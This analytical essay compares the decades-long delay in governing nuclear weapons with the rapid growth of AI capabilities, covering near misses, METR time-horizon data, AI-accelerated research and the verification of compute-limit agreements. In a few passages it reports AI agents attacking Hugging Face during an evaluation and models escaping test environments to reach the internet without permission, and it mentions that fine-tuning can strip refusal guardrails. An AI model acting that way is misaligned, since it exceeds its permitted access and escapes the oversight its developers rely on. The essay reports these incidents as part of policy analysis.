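Scott Sagan, of Stanford University, accepted that leaders fear nuclear war but denied that they fully control their forces. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he examined the American military's records and found many more dangerous incidents than he had expected. He argued that large organisations have their own interests, hide mistakes, learn slowly and add safeguards that interact in ways nobody planned.

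An accident in Greenland in 1968 illustrates this. The Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 circling over the early-warning station at Thule so that, if the station went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether an attack had destroyed it. One of these bombers crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If a bomb had exploded and destroyed the station, it would have looked to headquarters like the attack the bomber was there to detect. Arms Control Wonk (2013) notes that the United States then stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on airborne alert, seven years after Goldsboro and two years after a similar crash in Spain.

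Deterrence also does not easily explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against countries that could not retaliate in kind, such as North Vietnam or Iraq in 1991. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argues that a norm had developed that led American leaders to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable and not merely risky. Wellerstein traces the norm partly to Truman, who kept the bombs out of military hands for as long as he could. The norm may be weaker among the public. In a survey experiment that Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, a majority of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike on an Iranian city to save 20,000 American soldiers. The taboo may have restrained past leaders, but its strength may depend on who the leaders are.

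Benoît Pelopidas, a French scholar of nuclear history, thinks all these accounts underestimate the role of luck. In a 2017 article, *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck*, he argues that some crises ended well for reasons nobody controlled, and that experts who credit good management become overconfident. Dean Acheson, who had advised Kennedy during the missile crisis, attributed its outcome to "plain dumb luck".

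These explanations mostly cover different cases. Deterrence is probably the best account of why no American or Soviet leader chose to attack the other country, and the taboo helps explain restraint towards weaker countries. Neither explains why the Goldsboro accident didn't end in a nuclear explosion, since that didn't depend on a leader's decision. Deterrence made such accidents more likely, because the Air Force kept armed bombers in the air so that they would survive a surprise attack. Waltz could reply that even an accidental explosion would not have made a leader start a suicidal war. He may well have been right, but the explosion would still have killed people in North Carolina.

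### What the quiet years prove

If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of getting through 75 years without one would be 0.99^75, or about 47%. Avoiding nuclear war for that long would therefore be almost as likely as not, even at a risk that most people would find intolerable.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 75 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 2% | 22% |
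| 5% | 2% |

Seventy-five years without nuclear war make a constant risk of 5% a year hard to believe, but they barely distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Someone who began by thinking those two figures equally likely would now put about two-thirds of their confidence in the lower one and a third in the higher. At 1% a year, a nuclear war in the next 75 years would be slightly more likely than not.

The real risk also changed over time and was surely higher in October 1962 than in an ordinary month of the 1990s, so an average understates it at the worst moments. And if a nuclear war would have left nobody alive to estimate the risk, survivors would always find no such war in their past, however dangerous that past had been.

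Near misses give more information than quiet years, if historians can judge how near they were. Suppose ten incidents had been as serious as Goldsboro. If each had a one in ten chance of ending in a nuclear explosion, the chance of escaping all ten would be about 35%. If each had a one in a hundred chance, it would be about 90%. The disagreements about the switch, the torpedo and Petrov's superiors are about which of these probabilities is closer to the truth.

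American officials themselves took too much reassurance from the lack of an accidental nuclear explosion. In the late 1960s a safety review set a limit of one in a million on the yearly risk of such an explosion across the whole arsenal. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts could not show that the existing weapons met this standard in fires and crashes, or even how unsafe they were. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvements were enough, because no such explosion had occurred. But even with a risk of 1% a year, ten thousand times the standard, there would have been about a 74% chance of going thirty years without an explosion.

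### Would earlier treaties have helped?

An earlier test ban would have reduced fallout, but it would not have prevented the B-52 from breaking up over Goldsboro. A ban on hydrogen bombs would have made such a crash less dangerous. The largest pure fission bomb the United States ever tested yielded about 500 kilotons, an eighth as much as each Goldsboro bomb, so its blast would have reached about half as far. Only something as ambitious as the Baruch Plan could have removed the danger of accidents, and the plan's chances of adoption were always poor.

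Limits on the number of weapons and their readiness would have addressed the danger more directly. Sandia's 1959 study warned that the risk of an accident grew with the number of weapons, and the American stockpile roughly doubled between 1959 and 1963. No binding agreement limited the number of warheads or the number of bombers flying with live weapons. The United States could have grounded those bombers on its own at any time, as it did in 1968. But Air Force commanders feared a surprise attack, and an agreement that made one less likely would have weakened their case for keeping the bombers in the air.

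## How does the pace of AI compare with the nuclear timetable?

People who expect AI to outrun its governance often appeal to the nuclear record. Written out in steps, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments took decades to restrain nuclear weapons.
2. The causes of the delay were general. Rivalry, secrecy and the difficulty of checking compliance would slow the governance of any powerful technology.
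3. AI improves faster than nuclear weapons did.
4. So AI will get further ahead of its governance than nuclear weapons did.
5. Every route to an AI catastrophe therefore becomes likelier, because governments and companies have less time to test systems, pass laws and negotiate.

The first test ban came eighteen years after nuclear weapons arrived, and the world's stockpile peaked after forty-one. Those dates are reliable enough, but the speed of AI is harder to determine, and speed alone does not establish either conclusion.

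### Nye's twenty years

The American political scientist Joseph Nye had already applied the nuclear timetable to cyber security in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011). He judged that strategic thinking about cyberspace had reached the equivalent of 1960 by the calendar but was closer to 1950 in its ideas. The United States and the Soviet Union made no agreements about the size of their forces until the third decade of the nuclear era. The World Wide Web was about two decades old when Nye wrote, so he wondered whether governments were nearing the same point with cyber security. He later told The CyberWire, a security news service, that states take "about twenty years" to adjust to a disruptive technology.

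Nye thought governments took so long to cooperate because American and Soviet leaders first had to learn separately how destructive the weapons were, how easily false alarms happened and how much an arms race cost. More than two decades passed before these lessons led to formal cooperation. He also noticed that cooperation against proliferation started years before the superpowers limited their own missiles. He was careful about applying the nuclear analogy to cyber security, since a cyber attack could not destroy a society as a nuclear war could, and private companies own most of the internet.

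He advised governments to begin with criminals and terrorists, whom they all had reason to stop, and they more or less did. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime in December 2024, but no treaty specifically limits governments' own cyber attacks. Whether this fits a twenty-year rule depends on the dates one picks. A European convention on cybercrime opened for signature in 2001, twelve years after the invention of the web, and the UN convention came thirty-five years after it.

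Nye took a number of years from the nuclear case but made no claim about how much the technology would change in that time. The argument about AI includes such a claim, so it requires a measure of how fast AI is improving.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its researchers hire skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cyber security, and record how long each task takes. They then run an AI model on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its chance of success is 50%.

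METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the name "time horizon" causes confusion. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works, and the model usually finishes much sooner. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and an employee who already knew the code would be quicker.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR recalculated this in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days for the full series and 89 days for models since 2024 (METR 2026). Others use about four months, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already suggested for 2024. All of these doubling times are much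 shorter than that of the American nuclear stockpile during the 1950s, which was twenty months.

The estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reran the numbers in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but one plausible error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data therefore measure the horizon's growth rate more reliably than its length.

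METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, because the best models now complete nearly all of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

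In November METR tested models on longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task requires judgement. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

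The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 on the index, and OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), scores 167. The leading score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

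Task length, as METR measures it, has grown exponentially, while Epoch's index has risen at a fairly steady rate that later increased, even though the two cover much the same models. Unlike task length, the index has no natural zero, so a model with twice the score is not twice as capable and the index has no doubling time.

### Turning years of delay into doublings

A doubling time can be used to calculate how much technical change happens during a delay. Dividing the delay by the doubling time gives the number of doublings, and two raised to that number gives the growth in task length. If task length doubles every four months, a three-year delay contains nine doublings, and task length grows by a factor of 512. If it doubles every 196 days, the same delay contains about 5.6 doublings, and task length grows by a factor of about 48.

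| Delay | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4-fold | 8-fold | 17-fold |
| 3 years | 48-fold | 512-fold | 5,100-fold |
| 5 years | 640-fold | 33,000-fold | 1.5 million-fold |

By METR's figures, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. A three-year delay over this period would therefore have spanned an increase of at least 270-fold, or one doubling every four and a half months. The comparison is rough, and the later figure is at the edge of what METR can measure.

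The European Union's AI Act is an example of such a delay. The European Commission's draft, proposed in April 2021, regulated AI systems by intended use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators were still working on the text when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they later added a chapter on general-purpose models.

| Stage of the AI Act | Date | Months since the proposal | Months since ChatGPT |
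|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | April 2021 | 0 | 19 before |
| Political agreement | December 2023 | 32 | 12 |
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 39 | 20 |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 51 | 32 |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 | 44 |

The 63 months from proposal to enforcement allow almost ten doublings of task length at 196 days each, an increase of about 900-fold. Progress was slower at first, so it may be better to assume a doubling every seven months until the end of 2023 and every four months after that, which gives a little over twelve doublings, or about 5,000-fold. Counting from ChatGPT's release instead gives an increase of about 110-fold to 2,000-fold. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December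 2027 and August 2028.

These multiples don't measure how badly the law fits the technology. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law. Such a rule does not become obsolete just because models can handle longer tasks. The serious mismatch was that the original draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators could add them because they had not finished the law. If the EU had passed that draft within a year, the law would probably not have covered the systems people now worry about most.

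The AI Act also isn't comparable to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, because it is ordinary legislation within one bloc. Its closest nuclear counterpart is the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed less than a year after Hiroshima, so Europe was slow by that standard. The counterpart of the test ban would be a binding agreement in which rival powers gave up something they were doing with frontier AI, and none exists yet.

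Projecting today's models forward by the nuclear delay of eighteen years gives a meaningless result. If the 16-hour horizon doubled every four months, it would double 54 times and reach about 140 trillion working years, roughly thirty times the work everyone who has ever lived could have done in a forty-year career. No person could attempt such a task, so nobody could say how long it would take. At 196 days per doubling, the result is about 100 million working years, which is more than a million times smaller but just as useless. Long before then, something would have changed the trend or made task length a pointless measure, much as hydrogen bombs stopped getting bigger after 1961.

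### Does a longer task mean more danger?

Task length measures ability, mostly in software, but the danger a model poses also depends on things like which tasks it can do, who can use it and what its safeguards prevent. A model that can break into a hospital's computers, a task that would take an expert two hours, is dangerous whether or not it can also write a large program. Doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete might add no new danger, or it might let the model do something very harmful without help.

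Even as a measure of ability, the time-horizon scale is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 500-fold increase can likewise represent very different amounts of progress depending on where it starts.

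Real work also looks harder for AI agents than METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working on their own, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% time horizon of perhaps three hours on this work, compared with at least 16 hours on METR's tests for a model from the spring. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

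The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. His case about the present level is strong, but the evidence on growth is more mixed. In March OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, about seven months later, they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, lasting four to eight hours. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the doubling time on this real work was under seven months, so the lower horizon mostly delays the trend by a year or two. But Naam finds much slower growth since June at an 80% success rate, which is the more relevant standard for work that nobody checks.

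### From the laboratory into use

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that most technologies do good or harm only after people adopt them. It distinguishes advances in AI methods from the products that use them, and both from the slow process by which organisations change how they work. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. If AI spreads at a similar pace, regulators will have much longer to act than the doubling times suggest, and they can watch early uses go wrong on a small scale.

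This is a good reply to worries about AI in hospitals, courts or power grids, where managers are cautious and the law already requires approval. It is a much weaker reply when one company can cause the harm with a model it has not released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation. The AI companies themselves also adopt new models almost at once. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up 62% in a month.

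The nuclear comparison points the same way, since a large arsenal took years to build but a single bomb was enough to destroy Hiroshima.

### Will AI speed up its own development?

Each column of the table of doublings assumes a constant doubling time. METR's estimates suggest that it has shortened since 2024, and it might shorten further if AI takes over more of the research that improves AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this possibility. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

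The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, and its best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if staff are right about their own tasks, a company still has to wait for experiments and training runs, so its overall progress need not speed up by the same amount.

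These findings have serious weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. If it was, ordinary progress afterwards would look like acceleration.

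Forecasters have read the same report very differently. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors largely by themselves, less than a year away. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions sceptics who object to the missing data or credit Anthropic's enormous spending on compute. The essay argues that using AI as a research tool is an old practice and differs from letting AI control the development of its successors.

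The pace of AI depends heavily on whether the feedback can sustain itself. Better AI does more research, but each further improvement may be harder to find, and a small difference between these two effects greatly changes the outcome. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, there will be fewer than seven doublings in three years, about a 100-fold increase. If each one takes 10% less time, there will be almost 22, a nearly four million-fold increase. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it was not confident about that. Nobody can yet rule out either pattern over three years, so the table of constant doublings could be wrong by a wide margin in either direction.

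### Were the causes of delay general?

Some causes of the nuclear delay would apply to AI. Governments with a lead wanted to keep it, secrecy excluded people who might have improved decisions, and some activities were hard to check from abroad. Other causes were specific to the period, including the downing of a spy plane two weeks before a summit and Stalin's determination to have a bomb. With only one nuclear age to study, historians cannot reliably say how much of the eighteen-year delay came from each cause.

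The speed of nuclear technology explains little of the delay in governing it. The Baruch Plan failed when the United States had nine bombs, and the test-ban talks stalled over inspections and mutual suspicion. But technical progress did close off early opportunities to stop the hydrogen bomb and missiles with multiple warheads. This supports a narrower claim than the fourth step of the argument. Some agreements are practical only before anyone has tested or built a capability, and faster technology would give governments less time to reach them.

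Governments also have more to copy than they did in 1945. The United Nations was new then, and rival great powers had no system for accepting inspectors on their own territory. Officials can now borrow from the IAEA, export controls and hotlines, or from product-safety law, on which the Commission modelled much of the AI Act. These precedents save time in drafting but do less to make rivals willing to sign. The United States and Russia had decades of experience with arms control, but New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

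### Less time for what?

The last step of the argument is that a larger gap raises the risk of catastrophe. In the podcast *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez), the host explains that when a model helps build its successor, the successor arrives sooner, which leaves less time for safety checks. As a small example, METR's assessment at Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic finished training two more internal models around the same time. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grew by more than half during the assessment.

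AI could also speed up the checking, by running tests or reading records of what other models did, which would partly cancel the effect. But METR's November results suggest that models are worse at designing good tests than at the coding and experiments that advance their capabilities. This was a single exercise judged by METR's own staff, and the next models may do better.

"Every route" is too strong, however. Extra time helps testers find unintended faults and helps diplomats trying to stop a race. It does little against a government that deliberately uses AI to crush its opponents, since further testing would only make its tool more dependable. Some dangers also build up over years of exposure, as the risk of nuclear accidents did, and fast progress could reduce these dangers if it shortened the period of exposure.

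Fast progress can also leave too little time to carry out rules written in advance. Anthropic has committed to stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. That autumn, it said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently" reach that point, and Cotra, reading METR's report in November, thought it already had. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to settle the matter.

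## Where does the comparison with AI fail, and which way does each difference cut?

Critics have listed many differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Estimating governance lag also requires judging whether each difference would make the delay longer or shorter. Most would probably make it longer, but several would lengthen it in some ways and shorten it in others.

### What the comparison is for

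Hatz's review of 43 studies is a good guide to how researchers use nuclear history. She searched academic databases and the open web for works in English that mentioned both AI and nuclear terms such as "arms control" or "IAEA". She kept those that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case, then found others through their reference lists. She left out works that made no recommendations or that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in any depth.

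Hatz found that researchers often use the comparison without needing the two technologies to be alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from plans that failed, and show that serious people have considered radical proposals before. On this view, even working out why the IAEA would be a poor model for AI is useful. Her choice of studies made a favourable result likely, though, because researchers who saw little value in nuclear history would seldom have written one that qualified.

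Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), find the differences more significant than the similarities and would borrow more from agreements on cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons. A Foreign Affairs article of September 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval relayed in Russian, argues that admirers of nuclear governance exaggerate its success. Later that month, Gibbons (2026) complained in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks) that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy.

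Hatz and these critics disagree less than they seem to. The critics mostly object to copying nuclear institutions, which Hatz does not recommend either. But predicting that rules for AI will take as long to arrive as rules for nuclear weapons did requires a closer similarity than any use of the comparison she defends, because the causes of the delay must also be similar. The differences between the two cases therefore matter more for a forecast than they do in her review.

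### Uranium, chips and copies

Klyman and Piliero do see a helpful similarity in the finite physical inputs that both technologies need, which are enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb and large numbers of specialised chips for training a frontier AI model. In 2024 they estimated that the United States and China had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. If that is right, an agreement between the two governments could cover most of it.

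The similarity ends once a model is trained. Every nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material, but a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that can be copied for almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training it may have taken tens of thousands of chips, but a few servers can run it.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Klyman and Piliero warn that users can cheaply remove these guardrails by fine-tuning, or training the model a little more on data of their choice. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. Secrecy might not delay the spread of AI for long either. Hatz describes a 2022 study in which the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even an AI laboratory as secure as Los Alamos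 would leak its key ideas.

Copying would make a late agreement less useful, though it would not necessarily slow down negotiations. The world's nuclear stockpile has shrunk by more than four-fifths since 1986, which was possible because governments held the warheads and could dismantle them. No agreement could reduce the number of copies of a model in this way once thousands of people had downloaded it. The effect lag for that model might never end, although it would matter less as newer models overtook it and defences improved.

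### Checking an AI agreement

Governments check nuclear agreements largely by measuring physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that trained experts can test these measurements independently against objective standards. AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour before it happens. Some researchers try to infer what a model is doing from its internal calculations, but their methods are not yet good enough to convince the whole field.

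An AI agreement could avoid this problem by limiting the computing used to train models. A training run of 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would occupy roughly 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months. They would draw 40 or 50 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Such a data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment and a large power connection, which satellites can detect much as they detect missile silos. But satellite images don't show whether the chips are training a frontier model or answering customers' questions.

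AI has no real equivalent of the seismometer. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion from other countries without the tester's cooperation, but a training run sends no such signal across a border. The Partial Test Ban Treaty could do without inspectors because governments could detect open-air tests from abroad. Verifying an AI agreement would probably require the other side's help from the start.

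Counting chips resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. At each plant, inspectors take the amount of material present at the start of a period, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they find at the end. The difference should be zero, but no measurement is perfect. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. A large reprocessing plant can extract about 8,000 kilograms a year from used fuel, so a 1% error leaves 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, in doubt. The IAEA therefore also relies on seals, cameras and frequent visits.

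Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate items and only a few companies make the best ones. But they give off no radiation, so hidden chips are harder to find. As with plutonium, small counting errors matter. If a country with five million advanced chips lost track of 1% of them, 50,000 would be missing, more than enough for a training run of 10^26 operations.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the most hopeful case. Nuclear inspectors, as AI inspectors would, had to check companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information, and count dual-use items across whole countries while facing well-resourced adversaries. Baker argues that governments could reduce the difficulty of verifying AI agreements to a level that nuclear treaties have already handled. They would have to focus on things they can verify, chiefly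 chips, and develop the technical methods and institutional precedents in advance. But he thought governments would sacrifice less for AI verification, because they treated AI security as a fairly low priority.

The technical methods would have to show what a chip had been doing without revealing how its owner trained the model. In one design, each chip regularly uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a short digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights, but if the owner later altered the records, the fingerprint would no longer match them. An inspector chooses a stretch of the training at random, has the developer rerun it in a sealed facility, and checks that the result matches the next fingerprint. The records then show how much computing the whole run used.

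Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's declared chips, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But random checks would miss chips that the country had never declared, and older chips might not have a key. A government with a good laboratory might also extract the key and forge the records. Both sides would also have to trust the sealed facility. Nuclear scientists have spent decades on a similar problem, trying to design a device that can confirm a warhead is real without revealing anything else about it.

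Better training methods would also weaken an agreement that limits computing power. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, but the computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If it keeps halving every eight months, a model that needs 30,000 chips today would need fewer than 500 in four years. At fourteen months, it would need about 2,800. A fixed limit would therefore allow increasingly capable models, while a limit lowered over time would eventually apply to universities and ordinary companies.

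This objection is strongest against a permanent ban on a particular capability. It is weaker against rules for the world's largest training runs, because better methods make those runs more capable too. Copied weights are harder to deal with, since a limit on training doesn't restrict a model that has already been published or stolen. Developers can also get better results from an existing model by letting it reason for longer, which a training limit would not count.

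*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more modest agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, but could make its runs as large as it liked. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if the two did not match. The aim would be to warn each side of what the other was doing.

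Even here, Daley argues, solving one problem can worsen another. Better analysis of the records would catch more cheating but also let each side infer more of the other's secrets. Restricting the records would protect the secrets but leave more doubt, which opponents at home could use to demand stricter checks. He compares this with the dispute in early 1963 over the number of test-ban inspections. Each side's number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept, and governments would still have to make that judgement even with better chips.

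Verification will therefore probably lengthen the agreement lag. An AI agreement looks more like the underground test ban that governments failed to reach in 1963 than the open-air test ban they signed. Baker's preparations could change this, but in 2026 Daley still described chips with built-in means of verifying how they are used as a further step.

### Companies instead of governments

Governments designed and built the first nuclear weapons, while companies build most advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies and two from governments in 2023.

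National regulation could be quicker for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because a government that regulates an AI company is judging someone else's work. The Atomic Energy Commission was judging its own when it told Americans that its nuclear tests were harmless. Legislators can also try many AI models themselves, since companies sell them to the public, whereas a few dozen people decided, mostly in secret, whether the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb.

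AI companies have investors to satisfy and can lobby against rules. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) warns that the leading laboratories can change global security faster than governments and international organisations can design regulations. Gibbons compares the heads of these companies to an American president, who can order a nuclear attack alone, because their decisions could also eventually harm millions. She quotes the Foreign Affairs article's view that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a general and powerful capability. Truman could stop the atomic bombing with an order in August 1945, whereas stopping a company from publishing a model would usually require a law.

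Private ownership of AI does not prevent a treaty. Klyman and Piliero note that the Outer Space Treaty makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. Still, a government would have to control its own companies before it could promise anything on their behalf. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task, as it was with nuclear weapons. The nuclear timeline casts doubt on the claim that it is harder, since Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima, while the first test ban took eighteen years. The overall effect of private companies on the governance lag is uncertain.

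### One technology, many uses

Klyman and Piliero think nuclear weapons were easier to control because a sharp line separates civil from military use. A country can run power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. This fairly describes many countries today, but governance helped create the line. In 1946, Lilienthal's consultants found civil and military work hard to separate. The United States later sought agreements with nearly 50 countries under which they would use nuclear fuel but not enrich uranium themselves.

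AI does not yet have a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. A model that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this makes arms control difficult. If military and civilian versions of a technology look the same, inspectors have to examine them closely to catch cheating. If the technology is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, close inspection exposes commercial secrets and military weaknesses. AI has both problems, so they place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology, by contrast, has large, visible plants and far fewer uses.

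Inspectors have sometimes managed to tell similar-looking weapons apart. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and parts of the two looked alike from outside. American inspectors at the factory gate X-rayed a section of the missiles as they left, which helped them distinguish the two types without seeing the whole design. A similar test for military AI would need a reliable difference to detect. Vaynman and Volpe think leading states and companies could create one, for instance by using distinct hardware for military systems.

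Profits make restraint harder still. The signatories lost little trade by moving nuclear tests underground, but companies and governments might lose a great deal of income and power under a strict limit on AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that countries are investing so heavily because AI could make them much stronger. Wide use does help regulators in one way, because many everyday harms fall under ordinary product and consumer law. Wide use may therefore shorten the wait for national rules, but it almost certainly lengthens the wait for a treaty between rivals.

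### Frequent releases

Governments in 1945 had no weaker version of the atomic bomb to learn from, whereas AI companies release improved models every few months. Legislators can therefore see what one model does before a stronger one arrives, and the EU added general-purpose models to its AI Act while the law was still a draft.

Gradual progress also makes it harder to decide where to stop. A ban on the hydrogen bomb could have applied to its first test, which other countries would have detected. AI has no obvious equivalent because each new model would be only somewhat better than the last, so negotiators would have to choose a numerical limit, such as an amount of computing.

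Experts disagree about whether a long approach is dangerous in itself. In the same 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Rivals might misjudge each other in that period, so faster and more open progress could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which competition tends to discourage. Frequent releases probably shorten the proposal lag and speed up national rules, but they may delay a treaty.

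### A disputed danger

Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, but people still disagree about whether AI could cause harm on that scale. According to Minval's account of the Foreign Affairs article, AI developers' reports of models escaping test environments and reaching the internet without permission alarmed officials in Washington. But the incidents were remote from most people's lives and had not yet caused widespread damage, so they were unlikely to create lasting political pressure.

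Some critics also think the nuclear comparison misdescribes the danger. *Today's AI Threat*, published by the Stanford research centre CISAC, calls it misleadingly simple to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. Its subtitle compares AI to nuclear winter, the slower cooling that might follow a nuclear war. The paper warns that treating AI as an all-or-nothing threat could repeat the kind of thinking that made the nuclear arms race dangerous.

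Disagreement about AI should lengthen the delay in governing it, though perhaps by less than the contrast with 1945 suggests. The Baruch Plan failed despite shared fear of the atomic bomb, and governments took years to agree on a test ban even with public alarm over fallout.

### Systems that act without orders

Nuclear weapons can explode by accident, as one nearly did at Goldsboro. Unlike warheads, AI agents carry out tasks, and they can do so in ways their owners never intended, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

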